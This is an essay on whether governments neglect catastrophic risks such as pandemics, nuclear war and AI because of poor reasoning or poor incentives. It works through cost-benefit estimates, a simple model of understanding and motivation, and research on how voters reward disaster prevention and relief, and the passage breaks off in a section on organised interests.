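# Bad Incentives or Bad Reasoning: Why Institutions Neglect Catastrophic Risk

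## The two explanations and how they differ

A catastrophic risk is a small chance of a disaster on the scale of a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or worse. Governments hold most of the money and nearly all of the legal power that could reduce such risks. A number of economists, lawyers and philosophers argue that governments use this money and power far too little, even by the standards officials already apply to road safety or air pollution. The *reasoning explanation* is that institutions neglect catastrophic risk mainly because of ignorance, error or poor analysis. The *incentive explanation* is that they neglect it mainly because the people in them gain little by preventing it. People who accept the reasoning explanation will want to give officials better forecasts, which people who accept the incentive explanation will expect officials to ignore.

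### How large the neglect is

The most explicit arithmetic comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue for prevention by pointing to the vast number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley leave those people out and ask whether the United States government should spend more on prevention if it applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis and counts only American lives.

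They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they look at nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. To estimate the risk, they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI. Combined and spread evenly over the century, the three estimates come to about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then face roughly a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

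They propose a package of measures in response: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to lower nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. Their itemised costs total $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the ten-year risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit in four steps.

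1. With a world population under nine billion, a catastrophe that kills five billion kills any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. American agencies price small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them, and they express the price per expected death avoided, as the "value of a statistical life". The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
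4. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

The package's benefits of $646 billion exceed its cost of $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would still be $517 billion if the next generation were left out.

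Most of these inputs make the conclusion harder to reach. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weakest input is the reduction in risk. They support it with a thought experiment that imagines a huge set of worlds fitting the present evidence and asks whether the package would avert a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They find this plausible and may be right, but nobody has measured the reduction, and with the cautious version of the other inputs the package breaks even only if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points (0.08 if one counts only Americans now living).

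The calculation also assesses the package only as a whole. A package can pass overall even if some of its parts would fail, and a finance ministry would want to see each part. The result doesn't carry over easily to smaller countries either. A country with a fifth of America's population and the same value per life would count about $129 billion in benefits, far below the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries can share the cost. The arithmetic is fair, but the case then depends on countries negotiating an agreement.

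Their argument about ordinary pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If so, cutting the yearly chance of a repeat by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this cut would remove about a fifth of the risk. In 2019 the country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity, much of it on work poorly suited to the most extreme threats.

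The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar answer for AI by a different method. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models a person who divides income between consumption and safety. At the best division, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much the rest of a life is worth in years of consumption. His rough lower values are 0.01 for the first (a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level), 1% over two decades for the second, and 180 for the third ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000). Their product is 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income could be worthwhile. His fuller model puts the figure at 15.8% under its central assumptions, again with no weight on future generations. The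 figure falls to little or nothing when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones, too, is guessing how effective the spending would be.

The complaint that institutions neglect catastrophic risk is older than either work. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and concluded that all four deserved a greater response than they were getting. Parson (2007) examined that claim critically in *The Big One*. The case that institutions spend too little is strong for familiar kinds of pandemic and conditional for the other risks.

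The shortfall is puzzling because American officials already have the tool that exposes it. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered agencies to run cost-benefit analyses of major regulations. But the orders apply only to rules that an agency proposes, so an agency that never proposes a pandemic rule never has to defend its inaction. The legal scholar Michael Livermore, among others, has written about this gap in regulatory review.

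### Neglect as a failure of reasoning

Shulman and Thornley's one paragraph on the causes of neglect combines the two explanations. They write that people find it hard to appreciate how likely or how large a catastrophe might be, and that a person who works for a safer world gives up a lot and receives only a tiny share of the benefit. They add that politicians and regulators lack incentives to press for prevention, and that an ill-informed public is unlikely to thank them for it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, likewise traces the neglect of rare catastrophes to both psychological heuristics and political forces. Hardly anyone holds either explanation in a pure form, so the disagreement is about which cause is the main one, as the word "mainly" in the two definitions indicates.

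*Improving decision making in key institutions*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, is a good example of work that focuses on reasoning. It starts from the premise that important problems are complicated and leave many openings for errors of judgement. Political experts who forecast events up to five years ahead have sometimes done worse than simple actuarial models. If a catastrophe has never happened, forecasters have no past cases to count, and informed people disagree about how to read the signs. The profile argues that human decision making looks most inadequate in these cases.

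The profile's remedies follow from that diagnosis. It devotes the most space to forecasting, especially the psychologist Philip Tetlock's search for "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, began in 2011. The team found that the best forecasters combine many kinds of information, and that their pooled predictions tend to be more accurate than those of even the best individual. The profile also recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices reveal a collective estimate, and structured techniques such as the Delphi method, which brings a group of experts towards agreement through repeated rounds of questions. These are all *decision-quality reforms*, changes meant to improve what an institution knows or how it reasons.

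But 80,000 Hours concedes much to the incentives explanation. It says government officials face competing incentives that do not always favour better decisions. It warns that new methods are hard to introduce "where incentives are not geared towards accuracy", and that people with a stake in how an institution now decides may resist change. It admits that little is known about how much decisions in large institutions improve with better forecasts, and suggests that overcoming bureaucratic barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques. It also lists voting reform, corporate governance and official representatives for future generations under the heading of decision making. Most of these do not aid reasoning and are closer to *incentive reforms*, which change what officials or firms gain and lose by their choices.

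80,000 Hours writes in its profile that problems of adoption may be surmountable if reformers can show decision-makers that the techniques serve "the objectives they care about". Whether this works depends on what those objectives are, which is where the two views differ. It works for a health minister who wants fewer deaths over the next thirty years, but a minister who only wants to keep their job in the next reshuffle has no use for an excellent forecast of a pandemic in the 2040s.

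### Neglect as a response to incentives

The incentive explanation grew out of *public choice*, the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, as people do in markets. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) defended that assumption in *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. Economists of the time assumed that people look after their own interests when they shop, while political theorists mostly assumed that the same people seek the common good when they vote or hold office. Buchanan and Tullock could find no one who had carefully examined the idea that people "shift" their "psychological and moral gears" between shopping and voting. They proposed starting from the simpler idea that one person, with one set of values, does both.

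They saw politics at its best as an exchange that benefits everyone involved. In their illustration, Robinson Crusoe fishes well and Friday climbs well, so the two trade fish for coconuts. Both also want protection, and since one fortress will shelter two people, both gain by building it together. Preventing a pandemic also protects everyone, but the group is 330 million people instead of two. All of them are better off if the pandemic is prevented, yet no single person's work makes much difference to whether it is, so each has reason to leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley describe this collective-action problem, which arises even among people who understand the danger perfectly well.

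Critics often take the incentive explanation to mean that officials are selfish. Buchanan and Tullock called the purely self-interested "economic man" a caricature. They borrowed an example from the economist Philip Wicksteed, in which Paul repairs tents for a living. Paul may work for love of God, his church or his friends. Economic theory requires only that he is not weighing the interests of the people whose tents he mends. Similarly, a civil servant may work for the good of her department or party, or to pay her children's school fees, and the incentive explanation does not require her to be selfish. Buchanan and Tullock also expected their assumption to predict less well in politics than in markets, and they thought its validity should be judged against the facts.

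*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a later chapter from Buchanan's collected works, gives a methodological reason for assuming the same motives in markets and government. If an analyst assumes that people are greedy in markets and public-spirited in government, and then finds that government does better, nobody can tell whether the institution or the assumption produced the result. Holding motives fixed isolates the effect of the rules, which is what a reformer wants to know. This is a sound reason to model officials as self-interested when comparing institutions, but it is not evidence that they are self-interested.

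### Testing an institution against both failures

Economists had separated the two kinds of failure long before anyone applied them to catastrophic risk. In *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, Boettke and Leeson (2004) call them knowledge problems and incentive problems. The knowledge problem is how benevolent people would learn the right thing to do, and the incentive problem is what reason fully informed people would have to do it. Under Boettke and Leeson's standard of *robust political economy*, an institution must work tolerably well even when the people in it are neither benevolent nor well informed, because assuming either quality makes the institution easier to defend.

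Their examples come from the defence of markets. David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose every man a knave. Ludwig von Mises, arguing against socialist planning in the 1920s, granted the planners good intentions, great ability and a full inventory of the nation's resources. He argued that they would still fail, because without private ownership, factories and land would have no market prices, and without prices the planners could not compare one use of them with another. Boettke and Leeson conclude that socialism fails even in the easy case, while free markets work in the hard one. A reader can adopt the test without accepting that conclusion, which helps little with catastrophic risk because no market sets a price on a pandemic that did not happen. Officials use the value of a statistical life in place of the missing price.

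The test is useful for judging proposed reforms. A new forecasting unit in a health ministry may repair the knowledge problem, but a self-interested minister who can ignore its reports without consequences will do so when they are inconvenient. Directors of an independent biosecurity agency who serve fifteen-year terms have less to fear from the next election, but they may still spend those years preparing for the wrong pathogen. Each proposal passes only half of the test. Boettke and Leeson mostly treat the two failures in turn, drawing on Hume and Adam Smith for knavery and Friedrich Hayek for ignorance, but a real ministry suffers from both at once, and each can make the other worse.

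### Which repair would change more

The dispute becomes tractable when it is about which remedy would change outcomes more. Arguments about which failure is the "real" cause of neglect tend to go nowhere, because almost everyone grants that both exist.

A small model helps. Let *k* be the chance that the responsible officials understand a risk, and *m* the chance that they act if they understand it. Suppose also that nobody acts without understanding. Then

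chance of action = *k* × *m*.

Suppose officials are well informed but poorly motivated, with *k* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.1, so they act 8% of the time. A perfect programme of forecasting and analysis would raise *k* to 1 and the chance of action to 10%. An incentive reform that raised *m* to 0.3, which is still low, would increase the chance of action to 24% with *k* still at 0.8.

The ranking depends on how much officials understand to begin with. Only that starting level varies in the table, while *m* stays at 0.1 and the two repairs stay the same.

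| Initial *k* | Chance of action now | With perfect understanding | With *m* raised to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 10% | 6% |

Perfect understanding multiplies the chance of action by 1/*k*, while the incentive reform triples it. Better understanding therefore helps more when *k* is below one third. If reformers could repair either factor completely, they would gain more by repairing whichever was lower at the start. This is why it matters whether officials knew. If the files show that ministers had received accurate warnings, *k* was high and more warnings would have added little.

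Each repair also makes the other more effective. Starting from the first row, perfect understanding alone raises the chance of action by 2 percentage points and the incentive reform alone raises it by 16, but the two together raise it by 22, to 30%.

A reformer should consider how likely each reform is to pass as well as how large its effect would be, because some reforms are much easier to pass than others. Suppose the incentive reform has a one in ten chance of becoming law and the forecasting programme has a nine in ten chance. The expected gains are then 1.6 points and 1.8 points, so the forecasting programme comes out slightly ahead despite its smaller effect. These odds are invented, but there is serious reason to worry that incentive reform would be hard to pass, because the legislators who would have to vote for it often do well under the existing incentives.

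Factors other than bad incentives can lower *m*. Officials may understand a risk and want to act, but lack the legal authority, the staff or the agreement of another government. They may also understand it and honestly judge that schools or hospitals deserve the money more. So a low *m* counts against the reasoning explanation but does not prove the incentive explanation.

The more serious problem is that *k* and *m* may affect each other. Multiplying them is still correct, since *m* is defined as the chance of action among officials who understand, but we can't assume that changing one leaves the other fixed. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, give reasons to expect a link. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain almost nothing by becoming informed, and most sensibly don't. The two argue that democratic institutions weaken politicians'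 motive to reduce long-term risks and also hinder the gathering of information about them. On this account, incentives cause some of the ignorance. People's tendency to believe what serves their interests would add to it.

In the last row of the table, *k* is 0.2 and improving forecasting seemed to help more. But suppose that officials start to study prevention once they have something to gain from it, so that raising *m* to 0.3 also raises *k* to 0.6. The chance of action is then 18%, compared with 10% from perfect understanding alone. An analyst who recommended a forecasting programme because *k* was low would have missed that low *m* was keeping it low.

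Better information can also change incentives. Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care about these risks will make them vivid to the public, and that public support will then put prevention on the agenda. Such a campaign would use information to change what politicians gain. Suppose it raises *k* from 0.8 to 1 in the first row of the table, and also leads enough voters to punish neglect that *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The chance of action then rises to 25%, slightly higher than under the incentive reform. Separating these possibilities requires cases where officials received better information but their rewards stayed the same, or where their rewards changed but their information did not.

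## Elections and the rewards for preventing disasters

A politician who funds a flood wall may not benefit politically, for one of two reasons. She may have left office by the time the river rises, or she may still be in office but get no credit from voters for keeping the streets dry. These problems need different remedies, though people often call both short-termism. A longer term makes her more likely to be in office when the river rises, but it doesn't make voters more likely to credit her.

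### How elections shorten a politician's horizon

Suppose that a politician wins each election with probability *q*, and that she values a policy's benefits only if she is in office when they arrive. Benefits in the present term count in full. To collect a benefit one term from now she must win one election, so it is worth *q* times as much to her. A benefit two terms away requires two wins in a row, which happens with probability *q* × *q* if the results are independent. For a benefit *n* terms away,

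value to the politician = *q*ⁿ × value to the public.

If a politician cares only about benefits that arrive while she is in office, and has a 70% chance of winning each election, she values a benefit three terms away at 0.7³, or about 34 cents on the dollar. With four-year terms, this is the same as discounting at 9.3% a year. Also applying an ordinary discount rate of 7% a year, the rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, lowers the value to 15 cents.

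The formula understates the motivation of politicians who care about their party, their reputation or the country after they leave office. It also needs adjusting for a second-term American president, who cannot run again. Her own *q* is zero, though she may still care about her party's chance of keeping the White House.

A less obvious assumption is that voters give credit only when the benefit arrives. If they rewarded the politician at the ribbon-cutting for all the damage the wall would later prevent, *n* would be zero and her re-election chances would not matter, so a short horizon would not discourage her from building it.

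Short political horizons also discourage some kinds of prevention much more than others. A stockpile of protective equipment protects people as soon as it is complete. A politician with a 70% chance of winning each election counts that protection in full for the present term, at 0.7 for the next, at 0.49 for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 four-year terms. A permanent stockpile is therefore worth as much to her as thirteen years of protection would be to a politician who could never lose. A research programme that yields nothing for five terms keeps only 17% of its value to her.

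### What voters rewarded in American counties

The best-known evidence on whether voters credit politicians for disaster spending comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). It compares federal disaster spending with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, across nearly all of America's 3,141 counties. Federal records list each payment by county and programme, so Healy and Malhotra could add up what each county received in the three years before each election.

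They sorted the programmes by purpose. Relief included compensation to farmers for lost crops, grants to households and money for clearing debris. Prevention, which they call preparedness, included flood control, beach-erosion works, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They excluded from their main estimates a programme of firefighter grants that grew sharply after the attacks of September 11, because most of that money was related to terrorism. They used the logarithm of spending per person so that a few counties with enormous payments would not dominate the results.

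Their regressions in effect compare each county with itself. They test whether the president's party did better in a county after unusually heavy spending there, controlling for the national swing, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party. At that rate, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of prevention spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Healy and Malhotra could reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of spending had the same effect, so the result for prevention is not simply due to too little data.

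Governments spent as if they knew this. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election, while prevention fell from $1.41 to $0.53 (or rose to $3.55 if firefighter grants are included). A county received 1.8% more relief money for each percentage point better the president's party had done there at the previous election, but prevention money showed no such pattern.

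Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why prevention earned no votes. Projects that began and ended within a single term did no better, which counts against the idea that voters didn't know which president to thank for a long project. Relief in the year before the election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters did not seem to remember only the latest payment. Larger projects, which more people should notice, earned no votes either.

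They also checked whether voters gave delayed credit, rewarding the president's party when disaster struck a county that had received prevention money in the previous cycle. They found no sign of it. But in two of the four elections they could use, the earlier money had come from a president of the other party, which weakens the test.

The evidence did support one explanation, that voters seem to have rewarded direct payments. Relief won votes when it went straight to recipients such as farmers and households, while collective relief such as debris removal won none. Debris removal is recent and visible, and it comes after the disaster, so a preference for cure over prevention can't fully explain the result. Only 0.4% of prevention spending went directly to recipients, too little to show whether, for example, a grant for raising one's house above flood level would have won votes.

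Malhotra later applied the result to pandemics in an article for Good Authority, arguing that the United States was poorly equipped for one largely because voters do not reward politicians for being ready. Extrapolating from storms and floods to pandemics is plausible, since pandemic prevention is also a shared good for which voters receive no individual cheques, but the county data do not include any pandemics.

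### Whether short horizons can explain the gap

Healy and Malhotra write that the average dollar of prevention saves more than $7 "in a single election cycle". Those savings come in a later term than the spending, because they compared the damage in each cycle with prevention spending in the two cycles before it. Time horizons therefore matter, since a politician must win at least one election to be in office when the savings arrive.

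A 1% rise in prevention spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. To estimate lifetime savings, Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection depreciates at 6% a year and discounted the future at 4%. Together these shrink the savings by a factor of about 1.48 per cycle, and the savings over all later cycles add up to $15.35 for each dollar spent.

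We can now apply the re-election discount, assuming for now that voters credit the politician for every dollar of damage avoided and blame her equally for every dollar spent.

| When the savings fall | Worth to the public | Worth to a politician with *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One term after the spending | $5.0 | $3.5 |
| Two terms after | $3.4 | $1.6 |
| Three terms after | $2.3 | $0.8 |
| Later | $4.7 | $0.7 |
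| Total | $15.4 | $6.6 |

Her short horizon removes more than half of the value, but a dollar spent on prevention is still worth $6.60 to her. If *q* is 0.6, the rate at which the president's party kept the White House in those five elections, the dollar is worth about $5. A delay of one more term before the savings begin would cut the $6.60 to about $3. On these figures, short horizons alone would not deter a politician from the average prevention project.

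This argument has two weaknesses. First, the $7.37 estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13, and at the bottom of that range the politician's total is only about $1.40. Second, the estimate is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will be worth less. A politician with *q* = 0.7 counts about 43 cents of each dollar of lifetime savings, so she would stop once projects returned less than about $2.30. Horizons could explain the whole shortfall if every unfunded project returned less than that. Nobody has measured this, but the government was spending less than $2 per person over three years, and it is hard to believe that it had already funded all the projects that return $2.30.

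Voters' failure to credit politicians for prevention can explain the gap. If voters credit a politician with only a fraction *c* of the savings, the average project is worth *c* × $6.60 to her per dollar spent, and she turns it down when *c* is below about 15%. Even a politician who could never lose an election would turn it down if *c* were below 6.5%. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that *c* was close to zero. So for floods and storms, missing credit probably discourages prevention more than the risk of losing office does. This matters for experiments with longer terms, because a longer term makes a politician more likely to still be in office when the savings come but does not change *c*.

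Voters probably give even less credit for preventing catastrophes. In the United States, at least one natural disaster of some size struck in 95% of the county-election periods in the data, so voters had many chances to notice prevention at work, and they still did not reward it. They may never have occasion to be grateful for a measure that reduces the chance of an engineered pandemic. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security after September 11 as an exception. The government spent heavily on it, and every passenger can see it.

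### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019) showed in *Preventing Prevention* that perfectly rational voters could behave in much the same way. The politicians in their model understand the danger.

The trouble is that voters don't know whether the incumbent is honest, and they know less than she does about how likely a disaster was beforehand. They observe how much she spends on prevention, whether a disaster strikes and how much relief follows. Hartmann (2023) summarises these assumptions in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* and explains that honesty matters because a corrupt politician can profit privately from prevention spending, so she will spend even when the public doesn't need it.

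Suppose that 20 of 100 incumbents are corrupt and that the danger is serious 30% of the time (these numbers are invented). Corrupt incumbents always spend on prevention, while honest ones spend only when the danger is serious. On average, 20 corrupt and 24 honest incumbents will spend. A voter who knows only that an incumbent spent on prevention should therefore put the chance that the incumbent is corrupt at 20 in 44, or about 45%. A challenger from the same pool has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so it makes sense to vote for the challenger, even though most of the incumbents who spent were doing the right thing.

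Honest politicians can also foresee that spending on prevention will lose them votes. If they want to keep their jobs more than they want the extra protection, they will stop spending even when the danger is serious. Only corrupt politicians will then still spend, so spending becomes a sure sign of corruption and voters have even more reason to punish it.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, honest incumbents who spend nothing on prevention win re-election at very high rates, even though voters know that these politicians spend too little and leave the public exposed whenever the danger is serious. An incumbent who hasn't spent has given voters no reason to think she is corrupt, and an honest challenger would also underspend to avoid looking corrupt, so voters would gain nothing by replacing her. They can't easily fix this by promising to reward prevention, because corrupt politicians would be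 the most eager to accept the offer.

The model fits the incentive explanation, since every politician in it understands the risk and underspends to keep her job. Better forecasts might change a lot if they reached voters, but would make no difference if only politicians saw them. If everyone in the example knew that the danger was serious, all 100 incumbents could spend on prevention. Spending would then no longer arouse suspicion, because only 20% of the spenders would be corrupt, the same proportion as among challengers. Audits that stopped politicians from profiting on prevention contracts would have a similar effect.

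It is unclear whether real voters reason like this. The county returns show no reward for prevention, but no clear punishment either. Hartmann tested the idea more directly in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. Hartmann randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on prevention or relief and whether the work had been effective.

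Participants gave more credit for relief efforts than for prevention efforts, but they valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief. Hartmann concludes that voters expect prevention to fail more often than relief. He found no evidence that fear of corruption explained this expectation. Participants also seemed to view prevention efforts more favorably after seeing them succeed repeatedly over the experiment's six rounds. This is encouraging for disasters that recur often, such as floods, but severe pandemics are too rare for voters to gain similar experience.

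### What voters say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024), published in the *Journal of Politics* in November 2025, reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that earlier researchers inferred a lack of public support for prevention from election returns without measuring it. When asked which kind of disaster spending should have priority, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities chose prevention even among Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

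People will tell a pollster that they want more of almost anything, so Gilens and colleagues reminded respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. They also gave them nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among respondents who had read only the reasons for it, and average support for putting relief first was 0.61 among those who had read only the reasons for that. After respondents had read both sets, support fell to 0.72 for prevention and 0.55 for relief. Respondents found the risk of corruption, which is central to Gailmard and Patty's model, one of the less persuasive reasons for preferring relief.

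They also asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention. About 30% brought up prevention unprompted, compared with 33% who brought up relief. This makes it less likely that people were just agreeing with a worthy idea introduced by the survey.

The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra is an experiment about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Respondents said how likely they were to vote for a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more spending on either prevention or relief. They also judged governors who had refused to increase such spending. Increasing prevention spending gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

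Real votes give this some support. Gilens and colleagues found eleven referendums dealing only with natural disaster preparation that state legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums put forward by legislatures in that period. With only eleven cases, the difference is less than one referendum, so the result shows only that prevention is about as popular as other things on the ballot. Legislatures also tend to hold votes they expect to win. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a summary of the research, describes Americans as voting for candidates who put prevention first, but they did so in a survey about imaginary candidates.

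Warnings about California's flood risk became politically useful only after a disaster in another state. In January 2005 experts called the Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere.

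The survey has two weaknesses. It defined prevention as the government spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which comes close to promising that the spending will work. Hartmann's participants in Malawi doubted that it would. The pandemic may also have inflated support for spending. When Gilens and colleagues repeated the main questions with 2,104 people in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points and support for more relief by 3.0. The main finding did not change, as respondents still put prevention ahead of relief by a wide margin.

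In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found less enthusiasm for disaster preparation when people had to trade it off against relief. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between the two, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half. Gilens and colleagues read it as support, because it is far above the share that governments spend. Their reading seems better, since prevention received only about 6% of federal disaster spending by Healy and Malhotra's figures.

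Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would cost $2 million and save about $20 million in a flood, on a river that floods once every ten years. A majority favoured it, but over 30% opposed it or were indifferent, even though it looks like an excellent bargain. Ignorance explains part of the resistance. In another experiment, they told some respondents that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Respondents who weren't told this gave preparation $44 million on average, and those who were told gave it about $5 million more, a difference of only a twentieth of the budget.

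The most patient third of respondents allocated only about $2 million more to preparation than the least patient. Having lived through a disaster made no measurable difference.

### Wanting prevention without rewarding it

Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted when nobody told them about prevention spending, while Gilens and colleagues measured what people said after reading about it. The results can both be right, because voters can reward a politician only for something they have heard of.

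Suppose prevention would raise a governor's support by ten points among voters who know about it. If only one voter in a hundred knows, the overall gain is a tenth of a point, which would be very hard to detect in county election returns. Relief has an advantage regardless of voters' priorities because more people know about it. A farmer who receives a cheque for a ruined crop knows about the relief, and everyone else learns from news coverage of the disaster that help is on the way.

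Even voters who know about prevention and sincerely prefer it may choose a candidate on other grounds. The governor in the survey had no position on abortion, crime or schools, so respondents had little besides disaster spending to judge the governor by. Gilens and colleagues' results therefore show that prevention is popular, but not how much it would affect votes in a campaign with many other issues.

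Voters' distrust could also reconcile the results. People may want the levee but distrust the politician who proposes it, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, or doubt that she will manage to build it, as in Malawi. But respondents readily rewarded the imaginary governor without any assurance that she was honest or competent, which suggests that not knowing about the spending is a bigger obstacle for Americans than distrust.

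If so, the obvious remedy is for politicians to spend on prevention and tell everyone about it. They may fail to do this partly because they have misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. They found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. After learning what their state spent, respondents on average wanted it to spend about six times as much on each, according to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study. The legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A policy brief on the research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

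This is a reasoning error, which counts against treating elections as purely a problem of incentives. The legislators have a strong incentive to please voters and act on it, but they are wrong about what would please voters. In the previous section's model, a legislator can fully understand the risk of flooding (high *k*) and still be unlikely to act on it (low *m*) because of a mistaken belief about the electorate. An opinion poll could correct that belief without any change in the rewards voters offer.

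The error is also surprising, because few people have more reason to study voters than politicians, whose jobs depend on them. It may persist because elections never correct it. Legislators who think prevention is unpopular won't advertise it, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward it, and the next election seems to confirm what the legislators believed. Gilens and colleagues cite consistent evidence from a Canadian study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in which local politicians who thought voters could see past the short term were more supportive of long-term investments. The causation could run in either direction, since politicians who like such investments may persuade themselves that voters do too.

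But legislators who misjudge what voters want could still be right about what wins elections. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that an incumbent who funded prevention in the usual, unnoticed way gained no votes by it. Learning that 69% of Americans put prevention first would be of little use to such an incumbent. The misjudgement loses a politician votes only if publicity can turn the public's general approval of prevention into votes for her.

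The closest thing to a real test is Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency introduced in the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and it involved local businesses and community leaders so that many people knew about it. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the White House, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the agency chose the communities and other differences between them and the rest of the country may explain the result. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

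## Organised interests against a dispersed public

Voters choose a politician every few years, based on many issues at once, but a firm can lobby her about a single rule at any time. Between elections she hears mostly from people who have organised to reach her. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why these are often not the people with the most to gain.

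### Why ten firms can out-lobby 100 million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $50 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $5 billion, for a net benefit of $4 billion. Suppose also that $1 million of lobbying by either side shifts the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points. A firm that spends $1 million lobbying against the rule saves an expected $2 million, so it gains even if the other nine do nothing.

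The same $1 million spent in favour of the rule would be worth $100 million to the public. But someone who gives $10 to the campaign raises her own expected savings by only a thousandth of a cent. If the rule passes, she gets her $50 whether or not she gave, so she keeps the $10.

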